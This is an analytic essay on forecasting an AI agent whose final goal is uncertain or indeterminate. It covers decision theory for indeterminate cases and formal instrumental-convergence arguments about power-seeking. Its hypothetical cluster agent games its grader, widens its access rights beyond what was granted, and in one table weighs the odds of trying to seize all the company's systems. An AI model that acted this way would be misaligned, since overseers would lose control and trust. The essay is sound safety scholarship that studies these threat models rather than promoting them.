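The third requirement fails outright for an engineer who knows all the precise facts. Different ways of settling the goal describe the same system differently, and the system does the same thing under each description. P(A | G1) and P(A | G2) are therefore equal, so the weights don't affect the prediction.

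Most forecasters know much less than that, so a goal can still be evidence about the precise facts. Suppose the engineer thinks the agent is either bold, with probability 0.4, or timid, with probability 0.6. A bold agent games the grader whenever it can and would widen its access rights. A timid one games the grader in small ways but would leave them alone. It is indeterminate whether "its final goal is high marks" is true of only the bold kind or of both.

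| Way of settling the matter | P(G1) | P(G2) | P(widens, given G1) | P(widens, given G2) | P(widens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: only bold agents have G2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Loose: both kinds have G2 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging gives 0.4 on both rows, because the engineer's credences about the two kinds of agent determine the answer, whatever the two kinds are called. The formula therefore does no harm if she keeps to one row, but she can go wrong by combining numbers from different rows. If she reasons that the agent surely wants marks, which is true on the loose reading, and that something that wants marks would surely widen its access, which is true on the strict one, she gets a probability of 1. The mistake is easy to avoid with the table in view, but harder to notice when her credence in G2 comes from watching the agent and her probability of the act comes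 from a theory of what an ideal maximiser of marks would do.

### Forecasting, deciding and choosing

So far the engineer has only been forecasting, but she may also have decisions to make, and the agent makes its own choices. Averaging can be right for only some of these forecasts, decisions and choices.

Most of her decisions depend only on what the agent will do. If a lock on the access controls takes five hours of work and a breach would lose her twenty, the lock is worth installing when the probability of a breach is above one in four. She needs a forecast for this, and she needs a view about the goal only if it improves the forecast.

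Some decisions depend on the goal itself. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) contrasts two people who have learned that the candidate they might have promised to vote for is worse than her rival. One can't remember, after a party, whether he promised or only said how he would vote. The other remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and he was neither clearly too drunk to promise nor clearly sober enough. Each ought to keep his promise if he made one. The first can weigh the chance that he did, but the second knows everything relevant and the facts still don't settle whether he promised. Williams adds that promises and contracts can bring almost any indeterminacy into ethics, as when a builder agrees to install a water pipe "safely". If the company's contract with a customer forbids it to run agents whose final goal is anything other than finishing jobs, the engineer may know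 exactly what her agent would do in every situation and still not know whether she has to switch it off.

Williams says there is no consensus on what people in this position should do. He surveys three kinds of answer: reducing the problem to ordinary uncertainty, revising classical logic, and adopting a special decision theory for indeterminate cases. He has developed a theory of the last kind, in most detail for a person whose own interests are unsettled.

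### Alpha in the Cabinet

Williams builds his theory on the story of Alpha, who can invest for Omega's benefit or keep the money and throw a last party before he enters the Cabinet. Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years after it, +100 to riches and +10 to the party. If Alpha is Omega and invests, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The other three totals are calculated the same way.

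| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invests | +100 | −100 |
| Rejects | +10 | −90 |

If the person has an even chance of surviving, investing is better than rejecting, with an expected value of 0 rather than −40. But if it is indeterminate whether he survives, Williams writes, "we have no recipe for aggregating the rankings of the two columns".

Williams imagines repeating the offer, wiping Alpha's memory each time and varying the prize. Alpha might always accept or always reject. He might have a threshold: if he gave each column half the weight, for example, he would invest whenever riches were worth more than 20. Or he might be inconstant, sometimes accepting an offer and sometimes rejecting the identical one. Williams thinks that always accepting and always rejecting are both incompatible with the idea that what matters in survival is being the same person. If Alpha's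 self-interested choices never take Omega's welfare into account, then Omega is someone else to him, and the matter is not indeterminate. Williams argues that a threshold makes sense only if there is a hidden fact about survival or if truth comes in degrees. Someone who rejects both possibilities is left with inconstancy. Williams offers this only as a reason to take inconstancy seriously, and he spends most of the paper working out what a rational inconstant agent would be like.

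Williams's first rule, Caprice, comes from Brian Weatherson. It permits an act if the act is best on at least one admissible way of settling the matter, so Alpha may invest or reject. But Caprice also permits him to favour one column every time, or to adopt a threshold. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of admissible ways on which it is best.

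Two random choices in a row can go badly. Suppose that after Alpha invests, the broker offers to cancel the deal and refund half the money, which would pay for a mediocre party worth 5. Cancelling is better if Alpha isn't Omega and worse if he is. If Alpha randomised afresh, he would invest and then cancel about a quarter of the time, ending up with 5 or −95 when he could have had 10 or −90 by not investing. Williams's remedy is for Alpha, when he acts, to rule out every way of settling whether he is Omega on which the act was not best, and to randomise later choices over what remains. After investing, he has only "Alpha is Omega" left, so he turns the refund down.

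The scoreboard yields a prediction about what people say. Imagine 99 borderline patches running from almost red to almost orange, with 100 places to draw the line between the two. Someone who follows Randomize and sees only patch 91 has a 9 in 100 chance of calling it red. But if she starts at patch 1 and calls the first 90 red, only ten places for the line remain, and her chance of calling patch 91 red is 9 in 10. People do feel pressure to go on saying "red". Williams admits that they also go back and relabel the last few patches after switching, which his model doesn't explain. An engineer who asks an agent a long series of questions about what it wants might see early answers decide later ones in the same way.

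Adam Elga found a harder case. The broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to wait five minutes and then choose. Alpha knows that if he waits, he will choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If he isn't, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 he gets by rejecting now. Waiting isn't best in either case, so the rules forbid it, even though it looks like free money.

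Williams regards two of his several replies as stable. On the first, each way of settling whether Alpha is Omega favours a complete plan for every contingency. Alpha rules out plans as he acts, without ever changing his beliefs about whether he is Omega. Every remaining plan includes waiting, so he waits. Williams calls the second reply mind-making. Alpha assumes that he will act rationally in five minutes. If he is Omega, that means investing, so waiting is worth 101. If he isn't, it means rejecting, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best in both cases. This requires Alpha to be certain, in each case, of something that he knows has only an even chance of happening, and to come to believe after investing, without any grounds, that he is Omega. Williams is attracted to mind-making but calls it far more controversial than the alternative.

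Neither reply justifies Alpha in flipping a coin instead of waiting. A coin flip would cost the same few dollars and give him the same chances, but its value would still be 56 or −94, because Alpha would not be making up his own mind.

### Compromise and its defenders

The theory also rules out hedging. Williams imagines a doctor whose patient is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. She can give an excellent but expensive treatment, no treatment, or, as a hedge, a mediocre but cheap one.

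| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Cheap treatment | 50 | −5 | 22.5 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor merely doesn't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's rules forbid the cheap treatment, because it isn't the best option on any way of resolving the indeterminacy. She has to pick one of the other two arbitrarily. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and they can take that as a reason to doubt the rules.

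Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, objects that the rules also permit too much. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and After-Alice will come out. Alice can arrange for After-Alice to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice likes money. She hates Bob and wants him to be poor, but if she has to watch him being paid, family feeling makes her value his money as much as her own. If After-Alice is Alice, paying Bob is best, $20,000 comes next and $1 is last. If After-Alice is someone else, Alice doesn't care what After-Alice receives, so $20,000 and $1 tie for best and paying Bob is worst. Caprice therefore permits the $1 option, because it is tied for best on one way of settling whether After-Alice is Alice. But choosing it would be absurd, since $20,000 is at least as good either way and much better if After-Alice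 is Alice.

Bales concludes that nobody should choose an option that another beats in this way. He then offers two principles and stays neutral between them. The first, Modest, adds this condition to Williams's ban on acts that are best on no way of settling the matter. The second, Cardinal Hedging, allows compromise. Under it, one adds up each option's value across all the admissible ways of settling the matter and chooses the option with the highest total. In his example, Bertha can give $1,000 to After-Bertha next week, take $100 now, or take $50.01 now and let After-Bertha have $50.01 too. Adding each option's value if After-Bertha is Bertha to its value if she isn't gives 1,000 + 0 = 1,000, 100 + 100 = 200, and 100.02 + 50.01 = 150.03. Under Cardinal Hedging, Bertha should therefore give After-Bertha the $1,000. Bales adds that someone who thinks one way of settling the matter deserves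 more weight, perhaps because After-Bertha will be very like Bertha, can weight the values before adding them.

This is the closest anyone in this debate comes to defending averaging, but it concerns the choice of the person whose interests are unsettled, and it needs values that can be added. Bertha's values can be given in dollars, but the cluster agent's candidate goals are measured in jobs, marks and days. If the agent adds the figures for each option, keeping its present rights comes to 90 + 80 + 200 = 370 and widening them to 85.5 + 94 + 365 = 544.5. If it gives marks out of 10 and counts time in years, keeping its rights comes to about 98.5 and widening them to 95.9, so changing only the units reverses the choice. Bales says that a supporter of Cardinal Hedging must explain where the values come from and how they relate to ordinary utilities. It isn't clear what that explanation could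 be for an agent whose candidate goals have nothing in common.

The engineer's forecast doesn't have this problem. She averages probabilities of an act, which are all on the same scale.

### What an agent with an unsettled goal would do

Williams and Bales are writing about how a rational chooser ought to act, but a forecaster needs to know how this agent does act. With the same unsettled goal, that depends on the agent's decision rule. Suppose that 60% of the admissible ways of settling the cluster agent's goal give G1, 30% give G2 and 10% give G3. If the agent follows Randomize, it widens its access with probability 0.4. If it follows Cardinal Hedging, its action depends on its choice of units. If it follows Caprice alone, it may do either, and the rule assigns no probabilities. An agent that a company has trained to manage machines may follow none of these rules.

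In one case, averaging gives the right answer even though nothing settles the agent's goal. If the agent follows Randomize, the weights are the chances that each goal will guide its act, not credences about which goal it has. An observer could estimate these chances by watching the agent make the choice many times, since Williams expects an act's frequency in such trials to match the share of admissible ways of settling the goal on which the act is rational.

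Earlier choices should also constrain later ones. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, considers someone deciding whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity. Each act has a value Ax + (1 − A)y, where x and y are its values for the arts and for the homeless and A is the rate of exchange between them. Extreme values of A are wrong, but within a certain zone no value is the right one. A small improvement to one option therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma. Someone who has chosen once has narrowed the zone and should decide similar cases consistently with that choice.

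Suppose the cluster agent's goal is A × jobs + (1 − A) × marks, and nothing settles where A lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Keeping its rights is worth 80 + 10A and widening them is worth 94 − 8.5A, so keeping them is better if A is above about 0.76. Offering one extra job for keeping them lowers that threshold only to about 0.72, so both options remain open. If the agent keeps its rights without the extra job, it should afterwards refuse to give up four jobs for ten marks, since that exchange is worth making only if A is below about 0.71. Before its first choice, it could have accepted or refused the exchange. This pattern would give the engineers reason to think that the agent had made up its mind. Williams's model would not describe an agent that accepted and refused such exchanges regardless of its earlier choices.

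### The case for averaging

Epistemicists can say that the goal is always determinate, so the weights always represent uncertainty about a hidden fact. This satisfies the second requirement, but which fact is hidden matters for forecasting. If the engineer doesn't know whether the agent's planner maximises marks or jobs, learning the answer would change her forecast. If she knows all about the planner but not whether it falls just inside or just outside the hidden boundary of "wanting marks", learning the answer wouldn't change her forecast, because the agent acts the same either way. An epistemicist can coherently average over possible boundaries, but doing so gives no information about what the agent will do.

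Others treat the weights as degrees of truth. Williams argues in *Nonclassical minds* that because beliefs aim at truth, anyone who revises her view of truth must also revise her theory of belief. On this view, if "its goal is G2" is 0.4 true, the right credence in it is 0.4. But that credence isn't the probability that the agent acts as G2 implies, just as a patch that is red to degree 0.4 doesn't look red 40% of the time. An agent to whom G2 applies to degree 0.4 might always widen its access, if its interest in marks prevails only when a great deal is at stake, or it might never do so.

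The most practical argument is that the engineer has to act. She must either install the lock or not, and if she refuses to name a probability, her choice will still imply a range of them. This is right, but she needs the probability of the breach, and either the agent will widen its access or it won't. Alpha's problem doesn't apply to her, because the unsettled question in his case is whether he gets the money, which is what he cares about. She has a stake in the unsettled question only in cases like the customer's contract.

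Her original average may also have been legitimate. When she gave G2 a credence of 0.3, she may have meant that the agent had a 0.3 probability of behaving, in the situations that concerned her, as if it wanted marks. That is a claim about the agent's dispositions, and it is true or false even if nothing settles what the agent wants.

### Changing what the weights are about

A forecaster can make that reading explicit by putting her weights on things that are settled or will be. These might be inner mechanisms, dispositions, or the ways an unsettled goal could resolve at the moment of choice. In the full investigation of the cluster agent, a written sentence about jobs and a learned state that tracks marks both influenced its plans. Before the engineer knows how the two interact, she might consider three mechanisms.

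| What happens when the two conflict | Her credence | Chance that it widens its access on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| The written sentence always prevails | 0.5 | 0 |
| The learned state always prevails | 0.2 | 1 |
| It varies with the wording of the day's instructions | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Her forecast is 0 + 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32. The last row, on which the agent's final goal may be indeterminate, has a credence and a chance like the others. Its chance, 0.4, is the chance that a given day's resolution favours marks, and she can estimate it from how often the instructions use the relevant wording. If an experiment rules out the first row, her forecast becomes 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64.

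She can also measure how accurate her forecasts are. Suppose the engineers block and log any attempt to widen access, and the agent tries on 30 of the next 100 days. Only the last row can explain that. If she had forecast 0.32 every day, her average squared error would be 0.3 × 0.68² + 0.7 × 0.32², or about 0.210. A colleague who had forecast 0.4 every day would have an error of 0.220. But if nothing settles whether the agent's final goal is G2, they could not use any log to score the claim that it is.

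The repair has drawbacks. An engineer can use a goal to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has studied, whereas a table of mechanisms covers only the conflicts it describes. If the agent gets a new tool, she has to work out afresh what each mechanism would do with it, and she may end up asking what the agent is trying to achieve.

Mechanisms also have to be described, which can raise the old questions again. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that behavioural measures depend on the implicit assumptions in the researcher's formal model of goals and agents, and that probes depend on what inner states mean. It concludes that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well such a model fits the system. Calling a state "the one that tracks marks" takes a view about its content. The engineer can avoid some of this by describing the state by its effects, for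 example by saying that turning it up makes the planner choose plans with higher forecast marks, but this description is longer and narrower. Her list of mechanisms can be as incomplete as her list of goals was. The chance of each resolution is also only as stable as whatever produces it, so a new style of instructions or another round of training could change it suddenly.

Scoring forecasts also requires repeated cases. The engineer can score a hundred forecasts about small breaches that she is able to block. She can't do this for an act that the agent would take only once, when it was sure of succeeding, so she would have to draw conclusions about that act from the ones she can observe.

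The repair does nothing for the customer's contract, which depends on the goal itself. The company could ask to replace the clause with one about access rights and grading records.

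## What arguments for power-seeking assume about unknown goals

Unlike the engineer, who began with three candidate goals, Bostrom began with none when he predicted that capable agents will seek survival and resources. The later prediction that they will seek power also starts without candidate goals. Formal arguments for such predictions use a probability distribution over all possible goals to calculate how likely a goal is to favour the more powerful option. Turner and colleagues proved an influential theorem of this kind in 2021 for reward functions in reinforcement learning. The distribution represents the forecaster's uncertainty about the agent's goal, so these arguments rest on the assumption that the agent has a particular goal she doesn't know.

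### A random agent

Tarsney imagines an agent that moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). The agent's final goal is a utility function with values from 0 to 1, and the agent always maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance of this goal, Tarsney has a random process pick the utility function. The process must meet three conditions:

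- It is symmetric. If we swap the utilities of any two outcomes, the new function is exactly as likely as the old one, so the forecaster has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another.
- It is regular. Every region in the space of utility functions has a probability above zero, provided that the region has some volume.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. Functions that give every outcome the same utility have a total probability of zero, because an agent with such a function wants nothing.

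He calls an agent whose utility function comes from such a process a "random agent". His results have to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions, including those where the utilities of different outcomes are related.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options, and the first offers more of something, such as power. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence. Seeking more of the thing is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the first with probability 1. (It chooses at random between options that it values equally.)

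Tarsney also needs a definition of power that doesn't mention the agent's goal. He calls a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery and measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. On his simplest definition, inclusion, one option gives more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available plus some others. Suppose the cluster agent can run jobs in order of arrival or in order of size, and a new permission would also let it cancel jobs that it expects to fail. The permission can't leave the agent worse off, whatever its goal, because it never has to cancel anything. For some goals, cancelling is the best policy, and regularity guarantees that these goals have a probability above zero. An agent with one of these goals takes the permission, and any other agent is indifferent and chooses at random. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is therefore more likely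 than not to take the permission, which makes power in this sense strictly but not absolutely convergent.

The second definition, interiority, is more demanding. The lotteries available under the weaker option must lie inside the range available under the stronger one, with some room on every side. Suppose a month can end with all jobs finished, some finished or none, and the agent can currently give these endings only the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. More power would let it move 0.01 of probability from any ending to any other. If its utilities for the three endings are 1, 0.6 and 0, moving 0.01 from "none" to "all" raises its expected utility from 0.68 to 0.69. If they are 0, 0.4 and 1, moving 0.01 from "all" to "none" raises it from 0.32 to 0.33. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the endings gains from some such move, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

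Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is always useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they matter because any agent with preferences will run some risk for more power in the interiority sense, if the risk is small enough, and because the definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing, whereas a surviving agent can usually bring about that lottery, by doing nothing, and others too. An agent that receives free information can always act as if it hadn't. Resources such as money or computing power fit less neatly, because to fit they have to help with every end an agent could have.

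Most real options close off some possibilities, so they rarely meet either definition. Tarsney therefore also tries definitions that ignore which outcomes an agent can bring about. On one of these, an agent that can choose between outcomes 1 and 2 has more power than one facing a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. Power in this sense is strictly convergent. If the four utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent prefers the choice to the coin toss with probability 17/24, or about 71%. It prefers the coin toss if, for instance, it ranks both 3 and 4 above both 1 and 2. This result depends on symmetry between outcomes, whereas the arguments about inclusion and interiority relied on what each goal would favour.

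No definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose a project can end in four ways. Option A lets the agent rule out one ending and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one ending to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any ending but one, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants only one ending, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. A distribution over utilities can meet Tarsney's conditions and still give nearly all its probability to agents like the first or to agents like the second, so those conditions alone don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to take.

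Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no other position serves it better. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. If future AI agents live among many powerful rivals and none can get close to absolute power, he thinks the convergence of power may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

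### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. His forecaster has the same expectation of how well each possible world would satisfy Sia. She thinks a world is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it, and she can't infer how much Sia likes some worlds from how much it likes others. Gallow then asks whether Sia has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular act from *n* acts. As he says, this is a low bar, since an act can pass it and still be unlikely.

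If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the one it prefers. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, and two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Sia's expected utility for an uncertain act is an average of four desires, which tends to fall in the middle, while its desire for the known world may be very high or very low. If its desires are normally distributed, it chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. It also ranks the certain act last about 40% of the time.

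He finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. First, Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. It compares the better of the two worlds it could reach by keeping its desires with the one world it would reach by changing them. If its desires for all three worlds follow the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Second, Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one, it will pass up the first with probability 4/5, provided it has no more reason to want that prize than any other.

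Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Enhancing its own cognition may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A bias towards having more choices later can also work against survival. If playing Russian roulette gives Sia another choice each time it survives, while staying safe ends the game, Sia will tend to play. Gallow also proves that, when each of three acts has its own possible consequences, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each act, and therefore at most a 50% chance of choosing any one of them.

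Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Others may think that Gallow accepts too little. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 finished jobs will probably like one with 1,001, so desires for similar worlds are unlikely to be independent. Forecasters also usually want to know whether the agent's plan will begin with acquiring resources, rather than whether one complete plan beats another, and a great many plans could begin that way. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes favours such plans, but the bias against leaving things to chance may count against them, and his results don't determine which is larger in a realistic decision.

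Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. In the real-world decisions Gallow has in mind, Sia may care how it gets a result, so a world in which it calculates digits of pi all day differs from one in which it takes a break to seize more computers, even if it calculates just as many digits. Since no world can follow from both acts, no lottery is available after both, and inclusion and interiority never hold. Tarsney recognises that an agent may simply be averse to seeking power, and that no goal would then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

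### Each grade on a short list

Suppose the engineers have now ruled out every final goal for the cluster agent except G1, G2 and G3. They may still be uncertain which of the three it has or, if all three are admissible, its goal may be indeterminate.

Absolute convergence requires only a probability of 1, which doesn't rule out exceptions. If a distribution spreads its probability smoothly over all utility functions, every particular function has probability zero, and any three could be exceptions. But Tarsney's result about interiority holds for every utility function except uniform ones. If an option gives the agent more power in that sense, G1, G2 and G3 all favour it. The engineers can also check that none of these goals depends on how the jobs, marks or days of running come about, so they needn't worry that the agent might dislike how they do.

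If one of the three is the agent's goal, and the agent does what its goal favours, it will take the more powerful option. If it is indeterminate which of the three is its goal, it is still determinately true that the agent's final goal favours this option. The prediction then follows if the agent only does what is best by some admissible goal, as Williams's rules for unsettled cases require. This also explains why the engineers could expect the agent to accept the spare machines whether its goal was indeterminate or merely unknown to them.

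An agent that looked for a compromise might not follow those rules. Suppose one admissible goal was to have the cluster running and another was to have it switched off. If the agent added up each plan's value under the two goals, every plan could have the same total. The agent would then be indifferent to power that would help it achieve either goal.

There is also a difficulty about later choices. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain that their utilities won't change, but an agent with an indeterminate goal may resolve it one way today and another way tomorrow. Leave G3 aside, and suppose the month can end with every job finished, with top marks, or with neither. G1 values only the first ending and G2 only the second. With its present rights, the agent can bring about these endings with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Wider access would let it choose between three lotteries and any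 mixture of them:

- 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3
- 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3
- 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The present lottery lies inside this range, so wider access gives more power in the interiority sense. If G1 guides the later choice, the agent picks the first lottery, and if G2 does, it picks the second. If G1 and G2 are equally likely to guide that choice, wider access has an expected value by G1 of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which is less than the present 0.4. The figures are the same by G2. Wider access is therefore worse than the present lottery by both goals, although it would be better by either goal if that goal were sure to guide the later choice. If the agent instead commits to a complete plan, as Williams suggested for Alpha, the best plan by either goal begins with widening its access.

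For strict convergence, one part of the result about inclusion holds for every goal, namely that extra options never make an agent worse off. So if a new permission adds options and has no drawbacks, it is determinately true that the agent's final goal doesn't count against taking it. The other part, that the agent is more likely than not to take it, depends on the probabilities. Suppose the extra options are useful only for G2. On the engineer's original credences, the probability that the agent has G2 and takes the permission is 0.3. Otherwise it chooses at random, so the total probability that it takes the permission is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. If nothing settles the goal, her 0.3 can't measure her ignorance of it, and she can reach 0.65 only if 0.3 is the chance that G2 will guide this particular choice.

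A further problem is that results that depend on symmetry between outcomes may hold for most possible goals but for none of those on the list. Suppose the company offers the agent two new assignments. In the first, it manages the building and can choose to run either the lifts or the heating. In the second, it keeps working on the cluster, and a coin toss decides whether it runs the older or the newer machines. This has the same form as Tarsney's example, so a random agent would take the building assignment about 71% of the time, because that is the share of all possible goals that favour the choice over the coin toss. But G1, G2 and G3 all favour staying with the cluster, even on the worse result of the toss.

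An engineer who knows that the goal is one of the three shouldn't use the symmetric distribution, whether the goal is merely uncertain or indeterminate. If there is a fact about which goal the agent has, she can replace the distribution with credences in the three. If there isn't, she can look for options on which all three agree, or estimate how the agent resolves its goal. In this example it doesn't matter which she does, because the three goals agree.

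The same problem affects Gallow's standard of better than 1 in *n*, which is lower still. His bias towards keeping desires is also hard to apply when the goal is indeterminate. An agent whose goal is G1 has reason to resist a change to some unrelated goal, and so does an agent whose goal is G2. If G1 and G2 are both admissible as the goal of a single agent, both favour resisting that change. But each also favours a change that would make it determinately the agent's goal, so neither favours keeping the goal indeterminate.

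Near-absolute power passes the test in one respect, because it would best achieve every goal on the list. But the agent has to get that power first, and how much risk is worth taking to get it depends on the goal. Suppose the agent could try to take over all the company's systems. If it succeeded, it could keep the cluster up for 2,000 days and achieve the best possible month for jobs and marks. If it failed, the engineers would suspend it, with the same results as if they had caught it widening its access.

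| Candidate goal | Doesn't try | Succeeds | Fails | Favours trying if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (jobs finished) | 90 | 100 | 45 | 18% |
| G2 (marks) | 80 | 100 | 40 | 33% |
| G3 (days running) | 200 | 2,000 | 50 | 92% |

Trying is the better choice under all three goals if the chance of failure is below 18%, and under none of them if it is above 92%. In between, the better choice depends on the goal. The agent is most cautious with G1 because it already finishes 90 of the 100 jobs and so has little to gain. Tarsney notes this limit when he says that near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good.

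One could try to defend the general argument by taking its distribution to describe how training produces goals, so that 71% is the proportion of trained agents that would take the building assignment. This reading doesn't require the forecaster to be ignorant of a goal that already exists. But the symmetry condition would then be a claim about training, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the final goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random. It is hard to see why they would be when developers train agents to manage clusters and not lifts.

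### Useful power and pursued power

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to earn it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends this point by separating three claims. The first is that power would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. The third is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first.

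Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of their people. Convergence arguments also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

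The best reply to Thorstad is that his scruples belong to his final goal. If one utility function represents everything he values, robbing a bank scores badly on it, so robbery would not be a useful means for him. Tarsney's definitions already concern what an agent with a given utility function would choose, rather than what would help with one of its aims, so his results are about pursuit. This closes the gap between the first two claims for an ideal maximiser of expected utility, but only by counting every drawback of a means. Any such agent is willing to take power if doing so has no drawbacks, but if it has some, which may include harm to people, a forecaster has to know the agent's goal to say whether the agent would still take it.

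A defender of the third claim therefore needs a reason to expect agents without such scruples. Thorstad argues that counting possible goals doesn't provide one. In Turner and colleagues' theorem, "most" refers to the ways of reassigning an agent's values among the states it could reach. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We could swap these numbers, but that doesn't show that he could easily have turned out to like robbing old ladies. Adding more crimes to his options would produce many more reassignments on which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one.

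Thorstad calls another of his examples Dreamland. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour staying on because the agent can then visit more states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If staying on offered a choice of two final states and Dreamland offered ten, then with independent random rewards, the best final state would be in Dreamland ten times in twelve. Either we can make AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or we can learn little about what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach. The second is much more plausible, because a sensible agent would probably regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. The cluster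 agent's three goals don't distinguish between them either, so a forecaster with the short list would not make the mistake of counting them separately.

Thorstad also thinks that training makes extreme goals unlikely. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the search for a cure for cancer, and it refused, giving moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise the acceptable answer, but weaker evidence about its final goal, because a system whose only final goal was high marks would have learned to give the same answer. Thorstad's more general point that training can favour some goals over others doesn't depend on this example.

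Someone worried about power-seeking can accept that point and argue only from the goals that fit an agent's training. The cluster agent's training fits G2 and G3, and neither includes any constraint on access rights. But it may also fit a fourth goal, to finish the assigned jobs without ever going beyond the rights the company has granted. This goal rules out widening access even when there is no risk. If the engineer is merely uncertain and gives the fourth goal a credence of 0.2, her probability that the agent widens its access can still be as high as 0.8. If the goal is instead indeterminate and all four are admissible, it is no longer determinately true that the agent's final goal favours wider access, however useful that access would be for the other three.

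## How predictions of power-seeking differ in the two cases

The engineer can be sure that the cluster agent will accept the spare machines, whether its goal is uncertain or indeterminate, and she can be just as sure about a thousand copies of it. It is harder to predict whether the agent will seek wider access rights, because only G2 and G3 give it a reason to.

Suppose the company runs copies of the agent on many clusters, all with the same weights and instructions. If the agent has a goal the engineer doesn't know, every copy has the same one. Her credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.4 that this shared goal favours wider access. If nothing settles the goal, suppose that each copy resolves it separately when it makes the choice, with a 0.4 chance that G2 or G3 guides the act. Her credence and this chance needn't be equal, but using the same value makes the two cases easy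 to compare.

### One copy, ten copies and a thousand copies

| | All copies share one hidden goal | Each copy resolves separately |
|---|---|---|
| One copy widens its access | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| At least one of ten does | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| All ten do | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Average number out of 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 490 | 15 |
| The next copy does, after one has | 1 | 0.4 |

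The two forecasts are identical for a single copy, which has a 0.6 chance of not widening its access. If the goals of ten copies resolve separately, the chance that none of them widens its access is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. If the copies share a hidden goal, the other nine do whatever the first does, so running ten is no riskier in this respect than running one.

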